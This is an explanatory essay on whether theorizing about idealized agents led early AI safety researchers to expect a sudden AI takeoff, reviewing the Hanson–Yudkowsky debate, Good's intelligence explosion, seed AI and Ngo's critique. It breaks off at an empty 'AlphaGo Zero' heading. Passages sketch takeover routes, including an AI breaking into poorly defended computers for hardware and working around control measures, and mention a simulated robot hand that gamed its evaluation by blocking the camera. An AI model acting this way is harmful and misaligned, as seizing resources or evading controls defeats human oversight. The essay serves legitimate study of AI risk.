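# Did Theorizing About Idealized Agents Lead Early AI Safety Thinkers to Expect a Sudden Takeoff?

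## What takeoff, discontinuity and idealized agents mean

From about 2000 to 2015, researchers at the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, developed much of the early argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. Many of them expected AI to go from weak to overwhelming very quickly. Critics attribute this expectation to their reasoning about idealized agents, which are theoretical decision-makers without the limits of real machines. Defenders answer that the researchers based it on other grounds, such as human evolution, and built the theory to prepare for a takeoff they already expected.

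In the best-known early exchange, in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, before thousands of blog readers. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with decades of inventions that each led to others and no single moment when the world changed. Yudkowsky expected AI to become vastly more intelligent than people in anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting. People on both sides have used the same words while counting from different starting points and describing different patterns of growth, so the terms need to be defined first.

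### Idealized agents

An idealized agent is a theoretical decision-maker with clear goals and consistent choices. Unlike real systems, it never runs short of memory, loses track of its goals or falls back on a rule of thumb. A standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and chooses an action, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. To predict an action's results, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler programs. No physical computer could carry out that calculation.

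In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use an analogy with chess to argue for studying a machine that nobody can build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a famous chess-playing automaton, argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and then work backward from the endings. The full tree is far too large to build, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess, and without them it would be hard to explain why we should trust any practical shortcut.

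Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They thought researchers could already work on stating precisely what problem a reliable agent is supposed to solve, but would have to wait until such machines existed to explain why a particular one solves it. They conceded that theory often trails application in engineering, but claimed that certain theoretical insights have to come before application where a mistake can kill people.

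MIRI announced this program in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) and named it "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from another agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. The label is broad. The *Agent foundations* entry in Issawiki, a wiki on AI safety, lists decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, but also the design of agents that tolerate their programmers' errors and the problem of specifying what an agent should value.

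One part of the program is obviously connected to takeoff. It studies how an agent can reason reliably about more intelligent agents, including successors it builds. The introduction to Muehlhauser's *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015) describes the institute's subject as the behavior of highly advanced agents, "including those capable of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or quicker. This is the process behind what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

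### Takeoff and its clocks

Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. That is close to the working definition in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from a research group that studies the history of technological progress, and the group adds that the exact criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by how long they last:

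- fast: minutes to days
- moderate: months to years
- slow: decades or centuries

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter from a 2014 reading group. (A takeoff of several weeks has no category.)

Bostrom measures takeoff from the first machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent, so his starting point is later than the general definition suggests. If AI spent twenty years transforming industry and science before any single system had human-level general intelligence, and superintelligence followed six months later, Bostrom would classify the takeoff as moderate, even though it took about two decades from the time when AI still had little influence.

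Later writers changed what "slow" means. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Growth in Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than anyone alive has seen, and the whole takeoff could fit within Bostrom's "moderate" category.

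Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people hear "slow" and assume more calendar time. If AI improves smoothly, half-capable systems help build better ones, so the process may end sooner than if nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until late. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". One reader replied that "fast" had always suggested the slope of the curve to them, which is a third meaning besides calendar time and smoothness.

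### Speed and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend on a stated metric. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump by how many years sooner progress reached a given level than it would have on the earlier trend.

An imaginary program's score has doubled every month for years, and this year it rises from 100 to 409,600. There is no discontinuity, because extending the past trend would have predicted that score. Another program has been gaining two points a year when a new version raises its score overnight from 600 to 620. The improvement is only about 3 percent, but it is a discontinuity of ten years, because gaining those 20 points at the earlier rate would have taken that long.

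When time has passed since the last measurement, AI Impacts divides the gain by the past yearly rate, then subtracts the years that have passed. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

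Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit weight of explosive to a level that the earlier trend would have taken about 7,000 more years to reach. But the rating of the best chess program shows no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, even though machines overtook the human world champion in that period. So machines can go far beyond human ability at a task without a discontinuity of more than ten years.

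Applying this definition requires choosing a measure and a trend line. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

A smooth curve can also have abrupt effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the trend is the same in both years. A person who says "takeoff will be discontinuous" and another who denies it may therefore be describing the same future, and readers can't tell until both say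 what they are measuring.

### Sudden emergence and explosive feedback

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the distinction that most clarifies the debate. His *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separated two hypotheses that people had usually discussed together.

Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that human-level general AI arrives abruptly, without a long series of nearly-as-good systems before it. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel called this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI for years yields only narrow products of limited consequence, such as self-driving cars or programs that read medical images. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears with roughly the abilities of a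 human mind.

Explosive feedback is the hypothesis that once AI can do AI research, its capability grows at a sharply rising rate. Garfinkel called this "explosive aftermath". Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work, and an example in *Superintelligence 6* shows how weak the feedback loop can be before then. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labor and its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. That effect is too small to notice. For feedback to be explosive, AI must supply a large share of the inputs to its own progress, and further improvements must not become too hard too quickly.

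Issawiki's entry *Sudden emergence* describes a discontinuity *to* artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of a human mind, while its entry *Explosive aftermath* describes a discontinuity *from* AGI. This distinction is useful but slightly imprecise. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step goes only slightly faster than the one before, though the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

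Either hypothesis can be true without the other. A brain in a box might appear suddenly and then improve at an ordinary pace, because its next advance needs chip factories that take years to build. Or general AI might arrive by what Garfinkel called smooth expansion, in which AI takes over more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can do, other systems would already outperform people at most tasks, and an explosion could still follow.

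When someone says "hard takeoff", listeners often cannot tell which hypothesis the speaker means, and they can easily mistake an argument for one hypothesis for an argument for both. For example, the claim that a machine of human-level ability could redesign itself and quickly surpass people, if sound, describes only what happens after such a machine exists. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the claim leaves open how we reach that point, since progress must speed up along the way but could do so steadily, with each generation of AI helping a bit more than the last. Predicting a discontinuity requires the further assumption that useful self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible.

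Garfinkel complained that the classic writings argue at length for the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence but mostly assume that human-level AI will arrive suddenly. If reasoning about idealized agents shaped anyone's expectations, that assumption is a good place to look for its influence, since people rarely notice how they came to hold a premise they haven't argued for.

Different evidence also bears on the two hypotheses. Years of steady improvement across many systems are evidence against sudden emergence, but much weaker evidence against explosive feedback, which may have little effect until AI does most of the research.

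How suddenly general AI arrives affects how well safety researchers can prepare for it. If it comes like the proof of a theorem, which somebody may find tomorrow or in forty years, they will have no trend to extrapolate and little chance to practice. If it comes gradually, Garfinkel expects small failures to precede large ones. Garfinkel recalled a simulated robot hand that seemed to have learned to handle an object but had only placed itself between the object and the camera. Researchers can study such deception while it is still harmless. Garfinkel did not think warning was enough, and mentioned climate change as a problem that people saw coming and have still not handled well.

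Howie Lempel raised one connection between the hypotheses in the interview. He asked whether specialized systems that become good at programming AI might produce general AI almost at once, so that the feedback causes the sudden emergence. Garfinkel replied that technical progress involves many different tasks. Better computing hardware, for instance, requires chip design, factory construction and the procurement of materials. If AI learns such tasks a few at a time, research won't switch from human to automatic in any single year. But a believer in sudden emergence denies that AI will learn them a few at a time. Garfinkel put his reply conditionally, and it shows that the gradual picture is coherent, not that it is correct.

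### Three questions in one

People often answer different questions when they argue over whether theorizing about idealized agents led early AI safety thinkers to expect a sudden takeoff.

Whether the theory caused the belief is a historical question. The answer depends on who expected what and when, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether people who never used the theory came to expect the same thing. Yudkowsky was defending a very fast takeoff in 2008, six years before MIRI published its agenda, so a causal explanation has to rest on earlier and less formal thinking about ideal optimizers.

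To determine whether the theory of idealized agents implies a sudden takeoff, one has to examine what its definitions and theorems establish, and what else one must assume to draw conclusions about speed from them. The biographies of the people who developed the theory are irrelevant to this question.

Only the course of AI progress can settle whether the belief was right. Early thinkers could turn out to be wrong about one hypothesis, sudden emergence, and right about the other, explosive feedback.

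The answers can differ. A theory can lead people to a conclusion it doesn't support, and people can also reach a conclusion some other way and then build a theory to fit it. A belief reached through poor reasoning may still be true, so showing that abstractions misled the early researchers would not show that takeoff will be gradual. An intelligence explosion also would not prove that they had expected it for good reasons.

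## The early argument for a sudden takeoff, from Good to 2013

The argument for a sudden takeoff started as one paragraph about machines that design machines. Over the next five decades, its defenders added a mechanism, a guess about what kind of program would trigger the takeoff, and evidence from human evolution. Only some of these additions concern ideal optimizers, while the rest concern apes, economies and the state of AI research at the time. A critic who attributes the conclusion to theorizing about idealized agents therefore has to show that the other premises could not have produced it.

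### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing had already expected machines to overtake people quickly. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and in 1965 published the version that later writers quote.

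Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Its successor could do the same, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes this condition when quoting the passage, but some later quotations drop it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

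Good defined his machine only by what it can do, so it needs neither consistent preferences nor perfect reasoning. It surpasses people at every intellectual task, including design. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition doesn't specify how large each improvement will be. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows without limit, but if the first redesign adds one unit of capability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the thesis as holding that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed.

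Good's argument starts with the ultraintelligent machine already built, so it addresses only explosive feedback. He expected people to build the first such machine from vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought they would first have to understand the human brain better. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, because machines would design them.

### Seed AI

In 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky asked a simpler version of Good's question: if computing power was doubling every eighteen months with people doing the research, what would happen once computers did it? By 2008 he found this reasoning "horrifyingly naive", and by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter far more than faster chips.

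In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky was already writing about a seed AI, a small, well-understood program designed to reach high intelligence by rewriting itself. A seed AI can start well below human level. Its programmers improve it until it is good enough at improving its own code that each improvement helps it find the next one. The Singularity Institute also read Good as describing self-improvement. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize Good as proposing that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter, although he had written about machines designing other machines. They give the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

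Seed AI seemed a likely route partly because no other approach was working. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about why the others were failing in the 2008 blog debate that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), citing two projects by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It made some progress and then stalled. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

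Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc could do little beyond some counting and simple logic. He thought that the brain's own algorithms account for most of thinking, that people overlook them because nobody can observe them by introspection, and that AI researchers were stuck because they lacked insight into such algorithms. If he was right, adding facts and programmers would achieve very little until somebody had that insight, and then a compact program might be able to do a great deal.

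This was a guess about how people would build AI, supported mainly by the failure of the alternatives. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and drew the opposite conclusion. If knowledge is the bottleneck, a clever new architecture still has to acquire an enormous amount of it, which makes a sudden jump from architecture alone less likely. Neither of them could settle the matter by pointing to a working general AI.

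### When the optimizer improves itself

Yudkowsky's June 2008 post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* begins by defining an optimization process as one that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling a car's atoms at random would almost certainly not produce any vehicle, so whatever produces cars is doing a great deal of optimization. Human thought and natural selection both fit the definition. The definition is the premise that comes closest to the theory of idealized agents, because it describes minds by the results they steer toward and leaves out how they work. Yudkowsky noted that neither people nor evolution have consistent preferences, and he presented the description as an approximation.

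He then distinguished the optimizer from the things it optimizes. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than mutation and reproduction, but cats do not improve natural selection. On a few occasions, such as the origin of cells and of sex, evolution produced something that made evolution more effective, and everything afterward went faster. People likewise invented writing and science while their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky argued that throughout this history, the products of optimization had hardly changed the process that made them.

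Hanson checked this account against the record. If changes to the optimizer matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, of which perhaps two fit Yudkowsky's second rank of innovations and none fit the first. The three great accelerations in human history were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he judged similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson thought farming came from a slow accumulation of skill with plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists that only a large and dense economy could support.

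Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the post, and admitted that he had not thought of farming when he considered major innovations. Hanson replied that if changes to the optimizer had not caused past accelerations, there was little reason to expect a future change to cause one. He added that an AI with full access to its own code might not have the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky's account of history was the easiest part of his argument to test, and Hanson made the stronger case in this exchange.

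In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from December, Yudkowsky explained that an AI would be new because it could improve the mind it uses to make improvements. Suppose a programmer asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If the AI finds a better one, it can install it and start the next task with a better memory.

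Yudkowsky's analogy was a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, they have received $10 after one year and $20 after two, so the total grows linearly, as y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of growth depends on the total so far (dy/dt = m·y), and the total grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to brains and produced steady or slightly accelerating progress. Brains of roughly constant quality had then produced exponential progress in technology. He concluded that feeding that technology back into improving the brains should produce even steeper progress.

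He did not think anybody could solve such equations for a real AI. He claimed only that the process should either stall or explode, since steady growth at a pace people could follow would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". Eurisko had stalled. A compiler, which translates code into a form that machines can run, also stalls when it optimizes its own code. It gets faster once, perhaps by 50 percent, and then has nothing left to improve.

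The two outcomes leave out many possibilities. If progress follows dy/dt = √y, for example, returns always diminish, yet y grows forever, roughly as the square of time. Yudkowsky restated the claim in terms of human timescales, saying that an AI would improve either too slowly for anyone to notice or too fast for anyone to respond. That version is easier to defend, but it depends on how fast an AI would actually improve, and he had no numbers for that.

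Hanson compared the argument to a dot-com business plan. A founder analyzes many models of demand and finds that the company loses its million dollars in some and earns billions in the rest. The plan looks wonderful even if earning billions is very unlikely. But investors have seen very few million-dollar ventures return billions, so they are right to discount it. Yudkowsky replied that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, did earn billions. Hanson agreed that explosions happen, but said that being able to construct models with an explosion in them is little evidence that one will occur.

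Hanson argued more generally that it is easy to make up an abstraction that fits the distant future, so people should first test it on something nearby, where they can check the results. Hundreds of economists had spent decades testing the concepts of growth theory, while "optimization power" was Yudkowsky's own concept and nobody had vetted it. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers in that position might have failed to foresee them.

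Yudkowsky also argued that several abstractions can fit the same history. The steady improvement of computer chips might be a function of time, of growing investment, or of human researchers thinking at a certain speed. All three fit the past record, but they lead to different predictions once the researchers are themselves programs running on the chips. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's earlier model of an economy with machine workers treated progress in chips as given from outside and left out minds that think faster than people. So established economics did not settle the question either, though this was not evidence for Yudkowsky's alternative.

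### Reasons for a jump besides self-improvement

*Hard Takeoff*, the next post in the series, gives several other reasons to expect abrupt progress. A slowly improving AI might get far more hardware by renting it or breaking into poorly defended computers. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. Computer chips perform billions of steps a second while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a good enough algorithm might let high-quality thought run at computer speed almost at once. He also expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite both its own code and the standard textbook.

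One of Yudkowsky's reasons bears directly on sudden emergence. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet their abilities are far apart. He said that this evidence "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few final changes turn a mediocre design into an excellent one. But the two lineages had been apart long enough for many complex changes to accumulate, and he allowed that the threshold might not apply to AIs that people build. The argument's premise comes from biology, and he gave it much less weight than the argument from self-improvement.

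The following day he listed which outcomes were consistent with his analysis. In the one that worried him most, programmers with partial insight build a mind less intelligent than themselves but much faster, and it improves itself to superintelligence. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that programmers would smoothly bring an AI up to average human ability without the AI contributing much to the work, and he said this would be some evidence against his view. It would be inconsistent with his analysis if they then continued smoothly to the level of a very smart human and somewhat beyond, with no explosion.

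Yudkowsky also described an AI that modifies itself in provably correct ways, the case closest to MIRI's later work on idealized agents. He thought this was the only way to build a superintelligence that would reliably do what people want. He expected its designers' deep insight to speed up its self-improvement, but the need to verify every change to slow it down. The idealized self-improver was therefore his proposal for a safe takeoff, and the sudden takeoff he feared most was one from a messier program that nobody fully understood.

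### Why one project would pull ahead

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the speed of his scenario, while Hanson objected to its being local. Hanson did expect a large acceleration. By Yudkowsky's 2013 account, he predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. But he expected the whole economy to accelerate together, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest.

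Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can take over the world. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although he understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, his team never became extraordinarily productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

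Hanson made the same point about cities in a 2010 post. New York is enormously valuable, but nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to design a city that makes all the others obsolete, because cities work by getting many details right. He thought minds work the same way.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart missed the main point, because Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change the brains that did the inventing. He expected a local takeoff partly because AI projects could not easily share what they learned. In 2008 a programmer could download a database of chess games, but not a set of ready-made concepts to plug into a new program. Two AIs with different designs would store their ideas in different forms, and even two copies of one program might form concepts that the other could not read. He thought an AI would usually find it easier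 to learn from raw data than to buy another AI's thoughts, and easier to improve its own code than to adapt the improvement for another AI's code.

He also doubted that a group of specialized AIs would reach human ability together while each remained narrow, because human skills draw on many shared parts of the brain. He compared a machine with humanlike skill in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He thought an AI able to do biology research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs.

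These premises were guesses about how people would build AI, extrapolated from the incompatible programs of 2008. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. This, together with Hanson's argument that successful methods would make AIs more alike, had led him to regard a widely shared takeoff as "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local one, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be very large. If a project can turn a lead of a few days into an overwhelming advantage, it doesn't matter much whether other projects could eventually copy its methods.

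### The evidence from human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* focuses on returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a gain in intelligence yields when it is used to improve intelligence. In a nuclear pile, the corresponding number is k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky could not measure such a number for AI, so he looked for historical evidence that improving a mind does not quickly become harder.

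Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human lineage. By the report's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain about the size of an ape's, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in brains had required ten times the effort of the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that these are just three named points, and that nobody has shown the two improvements to be equal. He replied that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats shaped for speech seemed to him to have developed at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. He admitted that this was hand-waving, and the argument does require a measure of intelligence that we can't get from fossils.

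A more serious objection is that natural selection might have acted on brains a thousand times as strongly once early humans were competing mainly through their wits, which would hide steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky used population genetics to limit how large this effect could have been. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations. If the advantage is half as large, the mutation is half as likely to spread and takes twice as long. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, evolution would have nearly stopped, which did not happen.

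This calculation concerns reproductive benefits, which need not match gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that if early humans competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive reward. An AI working on a hard scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly cleverer than others.

Yudkowsky drew another argument from brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and consumes about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Human brains instead grew as their algorithms improved, so Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox.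 When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

The inference is evidence against the claim that a linear gain in intelligence always requires an exponential increase in hardware, because a fourfold increase was enough to get from chimpanzees to humans. As Yudkowsky said, it doesn't measure how much a larger brain helps, since most of the difference between the two species probably lies in the algorithms. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that the benefits of size had leveled off.

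The report also discusses at length the possibility that people are so far ahead of chimpanzees chiefly because they can talk, write and pass on what they learn. If so, most of the gap came from crossing a threshold that a species can cross only once, and there would be little reason to expect a similar gain from an AI becoming smarter than people. Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that people had crossed them all. People cannot copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite their own neural circuitry, but an AI might be able to do both. His reply makes further gains plausible but does not establish how large they would be.

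Yudkowsky doubted that hardware speed would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, even though processors were already very fast. A processor of 2013 could perform about 10^14 steps one after another in a day, while the longest conversation possible since people began to speak, at one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10^12 remarks. Thinking faster does not make a telescope or a particle accelerator work faster, but Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' thinking limits them more than their equipment does.

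The report does include an idealized agent, which Yudkowsky calls a rational agency. It invests wherever returns are highest and works around obstacles. If slow robot arms were holding an AI back, for example, it would put its resources into better arms. He contrasted this with a pile of uranium, which does not try to push out the control rod. He used the same economic idealization to explain why evolution balances the resources that go to brains against those that go to the immune system. The idealization gives a reason to expect an AI to look for ways past an obstacle, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that building better equipment might still take a long time.

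To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky also had to assume that whatever was easy for evolution should not be hard for engineers. He argued that this was likely because evolution proceeds by blind trial and error, while engineers can plan ahead. He said he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. But he granted that the difficulty curve for engineers could have a different shape from the one for evolution. Christiano later criticized the comparison because evolution, unlike AI developers, had not been optimizing for the abilities that set humans apart.

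## The charge that an abstraction misled its users, and the replies

Christiano objected to one premise, the comparison with evolution, but Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the kind of thinking behind the whole argument. In a September 2021 text chat with Yudkowsky, one of several that MIRI later published, Ngo claimed that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too heavily on a single abstraction, "recursively applied optimisation", and had neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

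The abstraction was the loop Yudkowsky had described in 2008, in which an AI improves the mind it uses to make improvements. Ngo thought focusing on this loop had led Yudkowsky to predict a dramatic jump from AI that can hardly improve itself to AI that improves itself enormously, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. Ngo did not deny that the loop could be powerful, but he thought AI would make a lot of progress before the loop drove a takeoff.

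Ngo also thought that Yudkowsky was repeating the mistake with consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their outcomes. Both agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. But Ngo doubted that we could infer much from this about the period before such an AI existed, when many other things would also affect what happened.

### Intelligence as momentum or as fitness

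In 2018 Ngo had described this habit of mind and called it "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality, in his account, thinks intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

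Ngo listed nine ideas that seem natural to such a person, including that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory beliefs are really bad even when nobody can say what harm they will do. He did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence because it works by brute force, and he said he would not call physics a simple description of biology for the same reason.

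A conversation with a friend about morality prompted Ngo to write down ideas he had been thinking about for some time. Ngo was willing to accept some contradictions among his moral intuitions. His friend replied that if Ngo's mind ran on a vastly larger brain, a contradiction like that would break his thinking. Ngo thought that a much smarter agent might still be a jumble of parts, as people are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale a person up. He later preferred to frame the disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AIs that people are worried about.

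None of the nine ideas is about takeoff. To infer a sudden takeoff from realism, one must also assume that a small team could discover the simple theory of intelligence, and that an AI built on it would go from poor to excellent with few stages in between. Yudkowsky expected seed AI for similar reasons. But someone could believe in a simple theory of intelligence and expect engineers to approach it gradually over fifty years.

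Ngo mainly explained his position and gave only a few arguments for it. He admitted that human intelligence, though messy, copes with many situations it did not evolve for, which supports the realists. But he said that an animal can also thrive in new surroundings even if no one can formalize fitness. One critic wrote that giving up realism entirely would hardly change their opinion of MIRI-style research. Ngo later wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now more or less endorsed the view he had criticized. His charge about takeoff could still be right, because an accurate abstraction can leave out whatever happens first.

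### A correct argument about the wrong subject

Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but disagreed with Ngo about what it was. He said the deep learning revolution had changed his views a lot. Researchers had found that they could make real progress by training a large neural network on thousands of specialized chips, which few people expected in 2008. He thought deep learning happened to come first and provided a way of getting powerful capabilities without self-improvement, but he did not think this showed a flaw in the theory of self-improvement.

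Yudkowsky compared his mistake to that of a founder who works out how to serve a million users, but whose company closes because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The founder's ideas about serving a million users may have been sound, but the company failed at an earlier stage. Yudkowsky said he had focused on an interesting way for AI to improve, which was also his best argument against Hanson, and had missed a more boring way. He partly blamed the audience of the 2008 debate. So many people had agreed with Hanson that Yudkowsky considered only how Hanson might be right, and not how reality might be more extreme than his own position.

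He also thought that saying the world is messier than an abstraction is nearly useless unless you can say which way the messiness should change your forecast. Ngo replied that you can, because messiness predictably makes the abstraction less applicable.

Ngo's best answer was that you can use an argument about self-improvement to predict what will happen only if you also assume that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. He said that adding that assumption turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such assumptions out loud.

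Ngo has the better of this step. Consider two claims:

- If an AI becomes good enough at AI research, it will improve explosively.
- AI will have little influence until it becomes good enough at AI research, and then it will have overwhelming influence.

Deep learning doesn't refute the first claim, but the second is false if some other method makes AI very capable beforehand. What people should expect, and how long they have to prepare, depends on the second claim.

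But Yudkowsky had a point that even if an abstraction matters less than its users expect, progress could be either slower or faster than they expect. By his account, the factor he had neglected made AI improve faster than he had predicted. So Ngo needs further evidence to infer a long intermediate period from the messiness of the world, because a neglected factor might just as well have produced a jump.

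Ngo argued more generally that the possibility of another surprise in AI should make us less confident that consequentialism will lead to human extinction. In the same way, he said, if researchers in 2008 had been told that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

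Yudkowsky thought another surprise was quite possible, but he compared expecting one that helps in a particular way to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. He said he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to be ready for an unexpected "miracle" anywhere. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean something with a negligible probability, and asked whether the chance of one saving us was more or less than 10 percent. Yudkowsky said it was less, largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one.

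### AlphaGo Zero

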